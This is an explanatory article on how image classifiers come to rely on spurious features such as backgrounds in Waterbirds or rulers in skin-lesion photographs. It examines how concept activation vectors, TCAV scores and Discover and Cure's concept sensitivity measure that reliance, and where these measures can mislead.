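# When neural networks learn spurious features during training, and whether later training removes their influence

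## Spurious features, ordinary training and what removing their influence can mean

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cat photographs taken mostly in bedrooms, where a bed predicts the label "cat". An image classifier trained on these photographs can score well by detecting beds, but it will then label a dog on a bed as a cat. The core feature is the property that determines the label both in the training data and outside it, which here is the animal itself. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a higher-stakes case, in which networks for recognising pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in X-ray scans instead of signs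 of the disease.

When does a neural network that starts with no knowledge of its task come to depend on a spurious feature, and does that dependence fade if training continues unchanged? The second question is harder to answer than it looks, because a feature can stop affecting a network's answers and still be present inside the network.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work on these questions uses one artificial set of pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and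 Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group. The background agrees with the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 images, which make up the majority group. The other 240 make up the minority group, so the minority share, m, is 5.0%. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so the background gives no information about the bird. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the labels are wrong.

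### What ordinary training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Random initialisation sets the weights to small random values, so the network's answers are close to guesses at first. Training uses a loss, a number for each example that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With the batches of 128 that Sagawa and colleagues used, an epoch on Waterbirds is about 38 steps.

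Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is training that only lowers the average loss over the training examples. The average loss has no term that separates core features from spurious ones, so training can use any feature that lowers it. The background alone can lower it by more than two thirds. A network that gives both classes a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69, while a network that uses only the background and gives the matching bird a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20.

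The remaining loss is very unevenly spread. Each majority image now has a loss of about 0.05 and each minority image a loss of about 3.0, so the 240 minority images account for three quarters of the total. ERM therefore still puts some pressure on the network to classify those images correctly. The network can do this by learning to recognise the bird or by memorising the 240 images, but only learning to recognise the bird helps it classify new images.

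The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of test examples the model handles worst. Average accuracy can hide failure on a small group, as the background-only network shows. It labels 95% of the training images correctly but gets every minority image wrong. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, yet most papers would report an average test accuracy of about 95%, because they follow Sagawa and colleagues in weighting the test groups by their share of the training data.

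Real networks start near this extreme and move away from it. After one epoch of ERM, the networks of Sagawa and colleagues had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group test accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 epochs, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the networks labelled every training image in all four groups correctly, so some of what they had learned about the minority images did not carry over to new ones. The final worst-group accuracy also depends on the settings. With the same architecture, ResNet-50 (a standard image network), Kirichenko and colleagues reached 73.8% with ERM, and Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, reached 68.8%.

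### Three things that "removal" can mean

A network can be divided into an encoder and a last layer. The encoder is every layer before the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer is linear, so it computes a score for each class by multiplying each of those numbers by a weight and adding the results. A spurious feature can be absent in three places: the outputs may no longer depend on it, the last layer may give it no weight, or the representation may no longer contain it. Here, *reliance* means that the outputs depend on a spurious feature, and *retention* means that the feature can still be read from the representation, whether or not the outputs depend on it.

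A toy network shows how these can differ. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers: b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The last layer computes the score w_b·b + w_s·s, and the network answers "waterbird" when the score is positive.

| Network | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land | Worst-group accuracy | Background readable from the representation? |
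|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_b = 1, w_s = 2 | 3 | −1 | 0% | yes |
| w_b = 3, w_s = 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% | yes |
| w_b = 3, w_s = 0 | 3 | 3 | 100% | yes |
| encoder produces only b, w_b = 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | no |

The last three networks have the same worst-group accuracy, although the background still affects the score when w_s = 1. This can cause errors when the birds are harder to see. For example, a blurred waterbird with b = 0.3, standing on land, gets a score of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the wrong label. When w_s = 0, reliance is gone but retention is complete, so refitting the last layer on data like the original could restore the reliance. The outputs can also be independent of the background when its weights are not zero. An encoder might carry the background twice, and a last layer with weights of +1 and −1 on the two copies would cancel it exactly.

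Real networks can behave much like the toy example. Kirichenko and colleagues took the network that scored 73.8% in its worst group and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, against 94.7% for a network trained on data with no correlation between bird and background. The encoder had evidently learned to recognise birds almost as well as it would have without the spurious feature, but the background outweighed the bird in the final score. They also found that the score for a full image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the toy example. This observation is the basis for last-layer retraining, in which researchers freeze the encoder and refit only the last layer, usually on balanced data.

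Whether a network retains a spurious feature needs a separate test. Izmailov and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the network's representation to predict the background instead of the bird. For an ERM network trained on Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracy was about 91% even in its worst group. Across the many architectures they tried, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict from the representation.

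A result like that does not show that the network relies on the feature, and failing to read a feature would not rule out reliance. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that information can be readable from a late layer without affecting the output, and can also affect the output before a linear classifier can easily read it. Other measures use different quantities, such as the last-layer gradients from which Wu and colleagues compute concept sensitivity.

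Poor worst-group accuracy can also come from a weak core feature, even without a strong spurious one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks, one on clean data and one in which chosen blocks of layers received data with a spurious correlation, and measured how much each block added to the error on clean test images. No single block accounted for the damage in the networks they fine-tuned. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deeper layers mostly by losing the core feature. In the toy network, losing the core feature would mean that b had shrunk towards zero, and setting w_s to zero would then help little because hardly any b would be left to read.

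Waterbirds has one serious weakness as evidence about when features are learned, because the networks in all the Waterbirds accuracy figures above started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, fitted only a last layer on balanced data without training the encoder on Waterbirds, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the encoder on Waterbirds first raised this to only 92.9%, so most of the ability to recognise the birds was present before that training began. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, argue that pretrained networks in general obscure the dynamics of feature learning, and they run experiments from random weights as well. However, a randomly initialised ResNet-50 performs poorly on Waterbirds, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn birds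 from.

### Simplicity bias

The common explanation for why the background comes first is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simpler patterns before, or instead of, more complicated ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts a finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a linear classifier can account for most of what a network has learned early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. *Position* (2026) reviews work by Refinetti and colleagues showing that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then the covariances (how pairs of input values vary together), and then higher-order statistics. Forests and oceans differ in average colour, so a network can probably learn the background at the first of these stages, but not the shape of a bill. Shah and colleagues gave networks two features that both predicted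 the label, one that separated the classes with a straight line and one that needed several cuts. The networks favoured the linear feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity in the literature that are not equivalent. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks are really biased towards patterns that occur often in the training data, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature. Results on Waterbirds cannot distinguish a bias towards simplicity from a bias towards frequency, because its four kinds of scenery are both visually simpler and repeated far more often than the appearance of any one bird species.

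A network with a simplicity bias may also come to rely on a more complex feature when it has more training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total description length is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. A model that uses the background has a smaller L and a larger D than one that uses the bird. The bird model gives the shorter total description once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features as predicted. The prediction concerns adding new examples and does not cover training for more epochs on the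 same 4,795 images.

According to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), two popular remedies rely on assumptions about what a network learns and when, and neither assumption has a theoretical justification so far. Just Train Twice, which trains a first network briefly and gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, assumes that the spurious feature is learned faster than the core one. Deep Feature Reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues' version of last-layer retraining, assumes that the network has learned both. Either assumption could fail. If a network learns bird and background at the same pace, the mistakes of a briefly trained network will not identify the minority images. If the encoder never learned the bird, refitting the last layer cannot add it.

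## How concept sensitivity is computed and what it can miss

Worst-group accuracy does not show which feature a network relies on. To find out when a network picks up a particular spurious feature, researchers need a measure specific to that feature that they can recompute after every epoch. Wu and colleagues proposed such a measure, concept sensitivity, as part of Discover and Cure (DISC), a training method that repeatedly identifies likely spurious features and alters the training images to break those features' link with the label. Concept sensitivity builds on an older tool, the concept activation vector.

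### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to locate a human concept, such as "striped", inside a network. The analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records their activations, which are the numbers a chosen layer produces for each picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the striped side. Multiplying an image's activations by the CAV, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the concept's activation in that image, a number that tends to be larger when the image contains stripes.

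An accurate classifier shows only that the layer carries information about stripes. To test whether the network uses it, Kim and colleagues defined the TCAV score (from "testing with CAVs"). They take an image of a zebra, move its activations a tiny step along the CAV, and calculate how fast the network's score for "zebra" changes. This rate is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h_k(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for image x, h_k maps those activations to the score for class k, and v is the CAV, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. A score of 1 means that moving the activations slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra image. A random direction should give about 0.5.

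The calculation is simple when the chosen layer is the last one before the linear layer. The score for class k is then w_k · a plus a constant, where w_k contains the weights for that class, so S equals w_k · v for every image. In the toy bird network described earlier, the CAV for a water background points along s, and the directional derivative of the waterbird score is w_s. S at this layer thus measures how heavily the last layer weights the concept. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, which is the same for every image, so it can only be 0 or 1.

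Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks whose reliance on a feature they could also check in another way. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote the class name at the bottom of each, and replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different share of captions replaced, and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on the captions should do badly. All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the TCAV score for the picture itself was high for that class. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is direct evidence that the TCAV score can track how much a network relies on a feature, although it comes from four networks and a conspicuous feature.

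### How Wu and colleagues compute concept sensitivity

Wu and colleagues start from a bank of 224 concepts, including colours, textures and household objects. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make 200 pictures of each. To fit a CAV, they take 150 pictures of the concept and 150 pictures of other concepts from the bank, and train the linear classifier on the representation. The rest of the calculation has five steps:

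1. Train a separate network with ERM and use its representations and predictions to divide the training images of each class into clusters. Wu and colleagues used two clusters per class on one of their datasets and three on the others.
2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", so that every environment contains every class. The clusters stay fixed, but the pairing changes at random during training.
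3. In each environment j, compute M_j, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the last-layer weights of the network under study. M_j has one row for each class.
4. Project each row onto the CAV, which gives one number per class and environment.
5. Choose the class whose numbers have the largest total across environments. The variance of that class's numbers across environments is the concept sensitivity.

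Wu and colleagues treat a large variance between clusters as evidence that a concept is spurious. For example, beds appear in only some kinds of cat photograph, so the link between "bed" and "cat" differs between clusters, while the shape of a cat is present in all of them.

The gradient in step 3 differs from the one in the TCAV score. Kim and colleagues differentiate the class score with respect to the activations, which at the last layer gives the weight on the concept. Wu and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the weights. Their gradient gives the direction in which the next training step would change the weight, and it can be zero even when the weight is large.

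### What the formula measures

Wu and colleagues define the measure for any loss and do not work it out for cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss described earlier. The calculation needs only the chain rule. Let p_c be the probability that the network gives to class c, and let y_c be 1 if c is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class c is p_c − y_c. The score is w_c · a, so the derivative with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c)·a. Projecting this onto the CAV and averaging over the environment gives:

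(v · M_j)_c = average over images in environment j of (p_c − y_c) × (v · a)

The first factor is the network's error on the image, and the second is the concept's activation. An image without the concept contributes nothing if the concept's activation on it is zero. The last layer's weight on the concept enters only through its effect on p_c.

In an invented example, there are two classes of equal size, cats and dogs, and two environments. Beds appear in 80% of the cat photographs in the first environment, in 20% of those in the second, and in no dog photographs. The activation of "bed" is 1 when there is a bed and 0 otherwise. An untrained network gives every image a probability of 0.5 for "cat", so the projection for "cat" is ½ × 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.2 in the first environment and ½ × 0.2 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.05 in the second. The variance is 0.005625. Once the network gives the true class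 a probability of 0.98, the projections are −0.008 and −0.002, and the variance is 0.000009. The error on each image has fallen by a factor of 25, so the variance has fallen by a factor of 25², or 625.

Concept sensitivity falls regardless of how the network achieved the better fit. For example, a network could ignore the animal and rely completely on beds, giving "cat" a probability of 0.98 whenever it detects one. The average includes only images with beds, and all of them show cats, so this network also has a concept sensitivity of 0.000009.

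The measure works better when the training data contain counterexamples. Suppose 5% of the dogs in each environment are also on beds. The share of cats among images with beds is now 0.5/0.55, or 91%, and a network that uses only the bed would learn to give "cat" that probability.

| Network | Sensitivity, no dogs on beds | Sensitivity, 5% of dogs on beds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, probability 0.5 for every image | 0.005625 | 0.005625 |
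| Recognises the animal, 0.98 on the true class | 0.000009 | 0.000009 |
| Uses only the bed | 0.000009 | 0.000186 |

With counterexamples, the measure distinguishes the network that uses only the bed from the one that recognises the animal, because the first has about 20 times the sensitivity of the second. But the bed network's sensitivity is still 30 times lower than the untrained network's, so the value would fall steeply over training while the network went from not relying on beds to relying on them completely. The roughly 20-fold difference would also disappear if the bed network later memorised the dogs on beds, because it would no longer misclassify them. It could still fail on new images of dogs on beds, as the Waterbirds networks of Sagawa and colleagues did on many new minority images.

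A high value at initialisation can therefore reflect the data before the network has learned anything. Wu and colleagues' proof for their method also supports this. With a squared-error loss and a simplified model of the data, the proof reduces concept sensitivity to the variance of the concept's presence across environments, which does not depend on the network's weights. This result is exact when the last-layer weights are zero. For other weights, the gradient in the proof contains further terms that depend on what the network has learned.

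The rule in step 5 also has a sign problem. The gradient points in the direction of greater loss, and in the example each image with a bed should raise the cat score and lower the dog score, so the projections are negative for "cat" and equally large but positive for "dog". Choosing the class with the largest total therefore assigns beds to dogs. DISC then blends pictures of the concept into images of every class except the chosen one, so the printed rule would put more beds behind cats and strengthen the spurious correlation. The proof uses the negative of the gradient, which picks the right class, so the formula in the main text is probably a mistake. The mistake can change the sensitivity itself only when there are more than two classes, because with two classes the projections for both have the same variance.

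### Clusters, batches and scale

Concept sensitivity also depends on choices that have little to do with the network under study. If beds appeared in half of the cat photographs in both environments, the two projections would be equal and the variance would be zero for every network, including one that used only the bed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat is on a bed, no method could tell which of the two is the core feature. In less extreme cases, a spurious feature still registers only if it is spread unevenly across the clusters. On Waterbirds, they found that the clusters captured only part of the difference in backgrounds, which they attribute to the very uneven group sizes. A core feature can also register if it is easy to see in one cluster and mostly hidden in another.

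Wu and colleagues save time by estimating each gradient from a small batch of images, but this random sampling pushes the value up. Suppose beds appear in half of the cat photographs in both environments, so that the true value is zero, and each batch has 16 images, the batch size they used for training on two datasets. For an untrained network, chance differences between the two batches would then produce an average value of about 0.0015, a quarter of the value in the uneven case. Averaging over many epochs would steady the estimate but not remove the excess, because a variance is never negative.

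Concept sensitivity also depends on the size of the activations. If each CAV has length one and all the activations double while the errors stay the same, every projection doubles and the variance quadruples. Activations often change in size during training, and DISC refits the CAVs as the network changes. Wu and colleagues observed a rise in sensitivity between two epochs under ERM on photographs of skin lesions. Such a rise could come from larger activations, a CAV that fits the concept better, or errors that have become more concentrated in one environment.

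### How far a concept activation vector can be trusted

All of this assumes that the CAV for "bed" points towards beds. Kim and colleagues warned that the procedure always returns a vector, since a classifier will find some boundary even between two sets of random images. They therefore fit many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each using a different random set for comparison, and discard the concept if the TCAV scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

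In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. They confirmed this on images, text, tables and combined image-and-text models. The variance of TCAV scores, however, often stopped falling as N grew, because some images have a directional derivative so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, reach the same conclusion for concepts with little real influence and propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded one.

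Concept sensitivity mostly avoids this second problem. It uses the size of the projection as well as its sign, so a steadier CAV gives a steadier value. However, the class chosen in step 5 can still flip when two totals are nearly equal.

The first problem can be large in practice. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted CAVs for the same concept against 30 different random sets and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the usual classifier, a linear support vector machine, the average similarity was only 0.40 for a ResNet-50 and between 0.22 and 0.45 across seven networks. Yet the ResNet-50 classifiers averaged 87% accuracy. Evidently, many different directions can separate the same pictures about equally well, and they may give different results when projected onto a gradient.

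Part of the variation came from the random steps in training the classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the classifier with a CAV that points from the mean activation of all the pictures to the mean activation of the concept pictures, which raised the similarity for the ResNet-50 to 0.82 at about the same accuracy. They also used only 60 pictures on each side and layers with hundreds of thousands of activations. Wu and colleagues used 150 pictures on each side and the much smaller representation before the last layer, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, so their CAVs may be more stable than these figures suggest.

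More pictures do not help if two concepts share a direction. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) made artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes to control which properties occurred together. When every combination was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became somewhat similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they became almost the same. Because of this similarity, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles" when only triangles could be red, although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not use the colour.

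This result is a problem for the study of spurious features, which by definition occur together with the class. A network trained on cats in bedrooms may come to represent cats and beds in overlapping directions, and the sensitivity of "bed" would then partly measure the network's errors on cats. Related concepts can also substitute for one another. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank for Waterbirds, the three most sensitive concepts for landbirds changed from bamboo, forests and flowerpot to canopy, ground and plant, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. They count this as robustness, which it is for the purpose of improving a network. But it makes the measurements harder to interpret, because a high value for "canopy" may reflect a related concept instead of canopies.

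A CAV can also change its meaning from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues found a case in which, according to TCAV, "cross" raised a class's score at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Such clear contradictions were uncommon. Concept sensitivity avoids them by using only the representation before the last layer, but it therefore cannot show where in the encoder a spurious feature arises.

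Accurate CAVs have proved difficult to fit for images of skin lesions, which Wu and colleagues included in their work on concept sensitivity. Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for clinical signs such as irregular streaks. With random images for comparison, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time (chance is 50%), so the researchers switched to images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Wu and colleagues used generated pictures of simpler concepts, such as "stripes". Their classifiers may well have been more accurate, but a direction that separates generated pictures of stripes from generated pictures of other textures will not necessarily pick out the marks of a ruler beside a mole.

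### Tests on networks with known spurious features

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious features in training images and checked whether the TCAV score would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the planted feature, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if this moved more than 85% of those images into the class the feature was planted in, and normal if no planted feature moved more than 10%. This check measures reliance directly because it changes the input and observes the effect on the output.

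When the researchers tested for the planted features, TCAV scores revealed the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the planted feature was not among the tested concepts, the scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. TCAV rarely indicated reliance on a planted feature in networks that ignored it. In a separate study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use. Those who saw TCAV scores for a spurious network and had been told which features to look out for gave it a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 among those who saw only the network's predictions. Without the warning, no explanation method led participants to reject the spurious networks conclusively.

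These results are about the TCAV score, and applying them to concept sensitivity would require a similar experiment. The large concept bank partly addresses the problem of unknown features, since the analyst does not have to guess the right one in advance. The bank includes "blurriness", but Adebayo and colleagues missed the blur with a CAV made for it, so having a concept in the bank does not guarantee that its CAV will work.

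The network may also rely on something people have no ready label for. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, looked for spurious directions without naming them first. They broke the activations from image patches into a small number of parts that add up to the whole. For each misclassified image, they calculated which small change in the activations would reduce the loss. On Waterbirds, this change tended to add a sea-background part to waterbirds the network had missed and remove it from landbirds misclassified as waterbirds. A part that behaves this way is a candidate spurious feature.

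They compared the candidates with the official labels for the spurious feature, using a correlation coefficient that runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. On Waterbirds, the candidates averaged 0.39 and the other parts 0.15. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the task and gender is the spurious feature, the averages were only 0.16 and 0.12, and no part exceeded 0.4. Suppressing the candidates raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets, from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and by up to 10.4 percentage points on CelebA. The CelebA candidates therefore affected the network's answers, even though the gender label describes them poorly.

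Vitry and colleagues suggest that their method may be too crude to isolate something as complex as gender, in which case the decomposition is partly responsible for the mismatch. Still, a CAV fitted to pictures of men and women could point in a different direction from the directions whose removal helped, and the network could have low sensitivity to that CAV while still making errors that correlate with gender.

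### Tracking concepts during training

Schmalwasser and colleagues used their faster CAVs to track concepts throughout training. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from random weights. After every epoch, they fitted CAVs for textures such as "polka-dotted" and "zigzagged" at the end of each of the network's four blocks of layers. They compared each texture with 100 random sets of images and recorded how accurately the CAVs separated the texture images from the random ones.

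The average CAV accuracy rose over training. Both this and the network's accuracy on test images jumped at the epochs when the researchers divided the learning rate (the size of each training step) by ten. Textures were easier to separate in the early and middle blocks than in the last one, but the pattern differed between textures. In a ranking by CAV accuracy over the whole run, "wave" came first in the first block, second in the second block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

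The joint rise does not establish that the network learns to use these concepts in its predictions, although Schmalwasser and colleagues read it as a sign that it does. CAV accuracy measures only presence, or retention if the texture is a spurious feature, and it would be perfect for the background even in the toy bird network with w_s = 0. Decoded correlation has the same limit, because it measures how well a new last layer can predict a feature from the frozen representation. The jumps are also ambiguous, because smaller steps reduce the random jitter in the weights, which could make textures and classes easier to separate at the same time without either depending on the other.

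To test whether the network relies on a texture it represents, one would have to compute the directional derivative w_k · v at the same epochs, or change the texture in the input and observe the output, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted tags. ImageNet also has no designated spurious texture. Stripes are a legitimate clue that an image shows a zebra, so even proof that the network relies on "striped" would not show that it had learned a spurious feature.

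## Concept sensitivity over training: ordinary training compared with Discover and Cure

Wu and colleagues tracked concept sensitivity while two networks learned to classify photographs of skin lesions, one with ordinary training (ERM) and the other with Discover and Cure (DISC), which alters the training images. The average sensitivity to three suspect concepts rose and stayed high under ERM but fell almost to zero under DISC. If sensitivity tracks reliance, ERM did not remove the network's reliance on these concepts, whereas DISC largely did. The test scores give good support to the claim about ERM but much weaker support to the claim about DISC.

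### The training loop

To stop a network from linking beds with cats, DISC adds beds to photographs of other animals rather than deleting the beds. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deleting features can add noise and cause overfitting.

Each epoch of DISC has five steps:

1. Shuffle the pairing of clusters, fit the CAVs to the current network and compute the sensitivity of every concept in use.
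2. Assign each concept to the class it seems to favour. Within each class, divide each concept's sensitivity by the total, which gives a set of probabilities.
3. For each class, draw a batch of training images from the *other* classes, and draw concept pictures according to the probabilities.
4. Blend each training image x with a concept picture c, pixel by pixel, into λx + (1 − λ)c. The label stays the same.
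5. Update the network's weights on the blended images.

Suppose "bed" and "wrinkle" are the only concepts assigned to cats, with sensitivities of 0.03 and 0.01. Three quarters of the pictures that DISC blends into dog photographs will show beds. Wu and colleagues draw the blending weight λ at random from a distribution centred on one half, so the dog photograph and the bed typically appear at about equal strength. The label is still "dog", so a network that uses beds to predict "cat" incurs a higher loss on these images.

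DISC in effect creates minority examples. This matters most on MetaShift, another dataset in the study, where all the training cats appear with sofas or beds and all the training dogs with benches or bikes. The minority share is therefore zero, and ERM never penalises a network for ignoring the animal.

Wu and colleagues recompute the sensitivities every epoch because a network may learn different spurious features at different stages of training. If the network stops relying on beds and starts relying on curtains, the method should mix more curtain pictures into the dog photographs after the next recomputation.

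### The concept bank and the skin-lesion images

The bank of 224 concepts has six categories: colours, textures, nature, city, household and a mixed group of animals, body parts and objects. Wu and colleagues found the generated pictures cleaner than real photographs, which contain correlations between concepts. For example, pictures of trees in one existing collection often included people.

For each dataset, Discover and Cure used the concept categories that could plausibly occur in it. For skin lesions, it used only colours and textures, which leaves at most 58 concepts. This excluded "hair", which is in the bank's mixed category, even though hair is a known spurious feature in the skin-lesion data.

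The lesion photographs come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the task is to tell melanomas from benign lesions. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled 2,594 of these images by hand for seven spurious features: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches on the skin. Networks trained to detect these features scored between 85% and 98%, where guessing would score 50%.

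In the original collection, the seven features correlate only modestly with the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built "trap sets", selecting training images that strengthen the correlations and test images that reverse them. A network that learns to rely on the spurious features will tend to misclassify the test images. Wu and colleagues used these splits, with 1,826 images for training, 154 for validation and 618 for testing.

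Even after this selection, each correlation is far weaker than the one in Waterbirds. Wu and colleagues measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and got 0.411 for rulers, 0.215 for ink and 0.184 for gel bubbles. If half the lesions were melanomas and half the images contained a ruler, a value of 0.411 would correspond to a minority share of about 29%, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. The network therefore trains on many images in which relying on the ruler would give the wrong diagnosis.

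The reversal is also uneven across artifacts. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, applied an adapted version of the procedure to about 20,600 ISIC images and listed how each artifact correlated with the diagnosis. For rulers, the correlation was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set. For gel bubbles, it was about 0.05 in both. For patches, it was negative in both, so a network that relied on patches would not have been misled by a reversal.

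### What the curves show

Wu and colleagues summed each concept's sensitivity over all epochs to find the concepts that mattered most for skin lesions. The totals were largest for "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). Under Discover and Cure (DISC), all three had relatively high sensitivities early in training, and their average then fell almost to zero. Under ordinary training (ERM), the average rose and was still high at the end. Wu and colleagues interpret the early values as a sign that networks tend to learn spurious features first, and the late ERM values as a sign that the network had retained them.

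The early values are weak evidence, because even an untrained network can have a high sensitivity. The high values at the end of ERM training are more informative. If the errors had shrunk by a factor of 25, as in the earlier example with cats and dogs, the activations would have had to grow 25-fold just to keep the sensitivity at its starting level. It seems more likely that the network was still making sizeable errors in some clusters. Relying on rulers would cause such errors, because the ruler suggests the wrong label in many training images, but so would failing to learn the training set very well.

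The near-zero values under DISC are also ambiguous. DISC computes sensitivity on the unblended images, and a close fit to those images would be enough to produce near-zero values.

The choice of concepts makes the contrast harder to generalise. Wu and colleagues picked the three concepts by their sensitivity, apparently in the DISC run, and DISC blends in pictures of the most sensitive concepts most often. Sensitivity to these three would therefore be expected to fall the most, and the plotted average leaves out the other 55. Because DISC uses sensitivity to decide what to blend in, a low final sensitivity mostly confirms that the method reduced the measure it targets, and other evidence is needed to show that the network stopped relying on spurious features.

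On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues found that the network's average sensitivity to concepts linked to landbirds, such as bamboo and forests, was lower at the end of DISC training than at the start. They describe the network as having reached a "sweet spot" where spurious concepts no longer affect it. Without a matching curve for ERM, this result adds little to the comparison between the two methods.

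### Test scores and remaining reliance

For skin lesions, Wu and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The other rows of the table show accuracy on the group where the network is least accurate. FMoW is a set of satellite images grouped by world region.

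| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ordinary augmentation | Best of ten other methods | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (AUROC) | 36.4% | 38.9% | 45.5% | 55.1% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 76.4% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 36.1% |

The ERM score of 36.4% is the best evidence of reliance in the study. A network that had learned nothing, or had only memorised its training images, would score about 50%. To score far below that, a network has to use something that was positively associated with melanoma in training and negatively associated with it in the test. For comparison, a network that ranked lesions only by whether a ruler was present would score about 29% if the association of 0.411 were exactly reversed and both classes and rulers were evenly split. Unlike the sensitivity curve, this argument does not depend on the clusters,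 the CAVs or the size of the activations.

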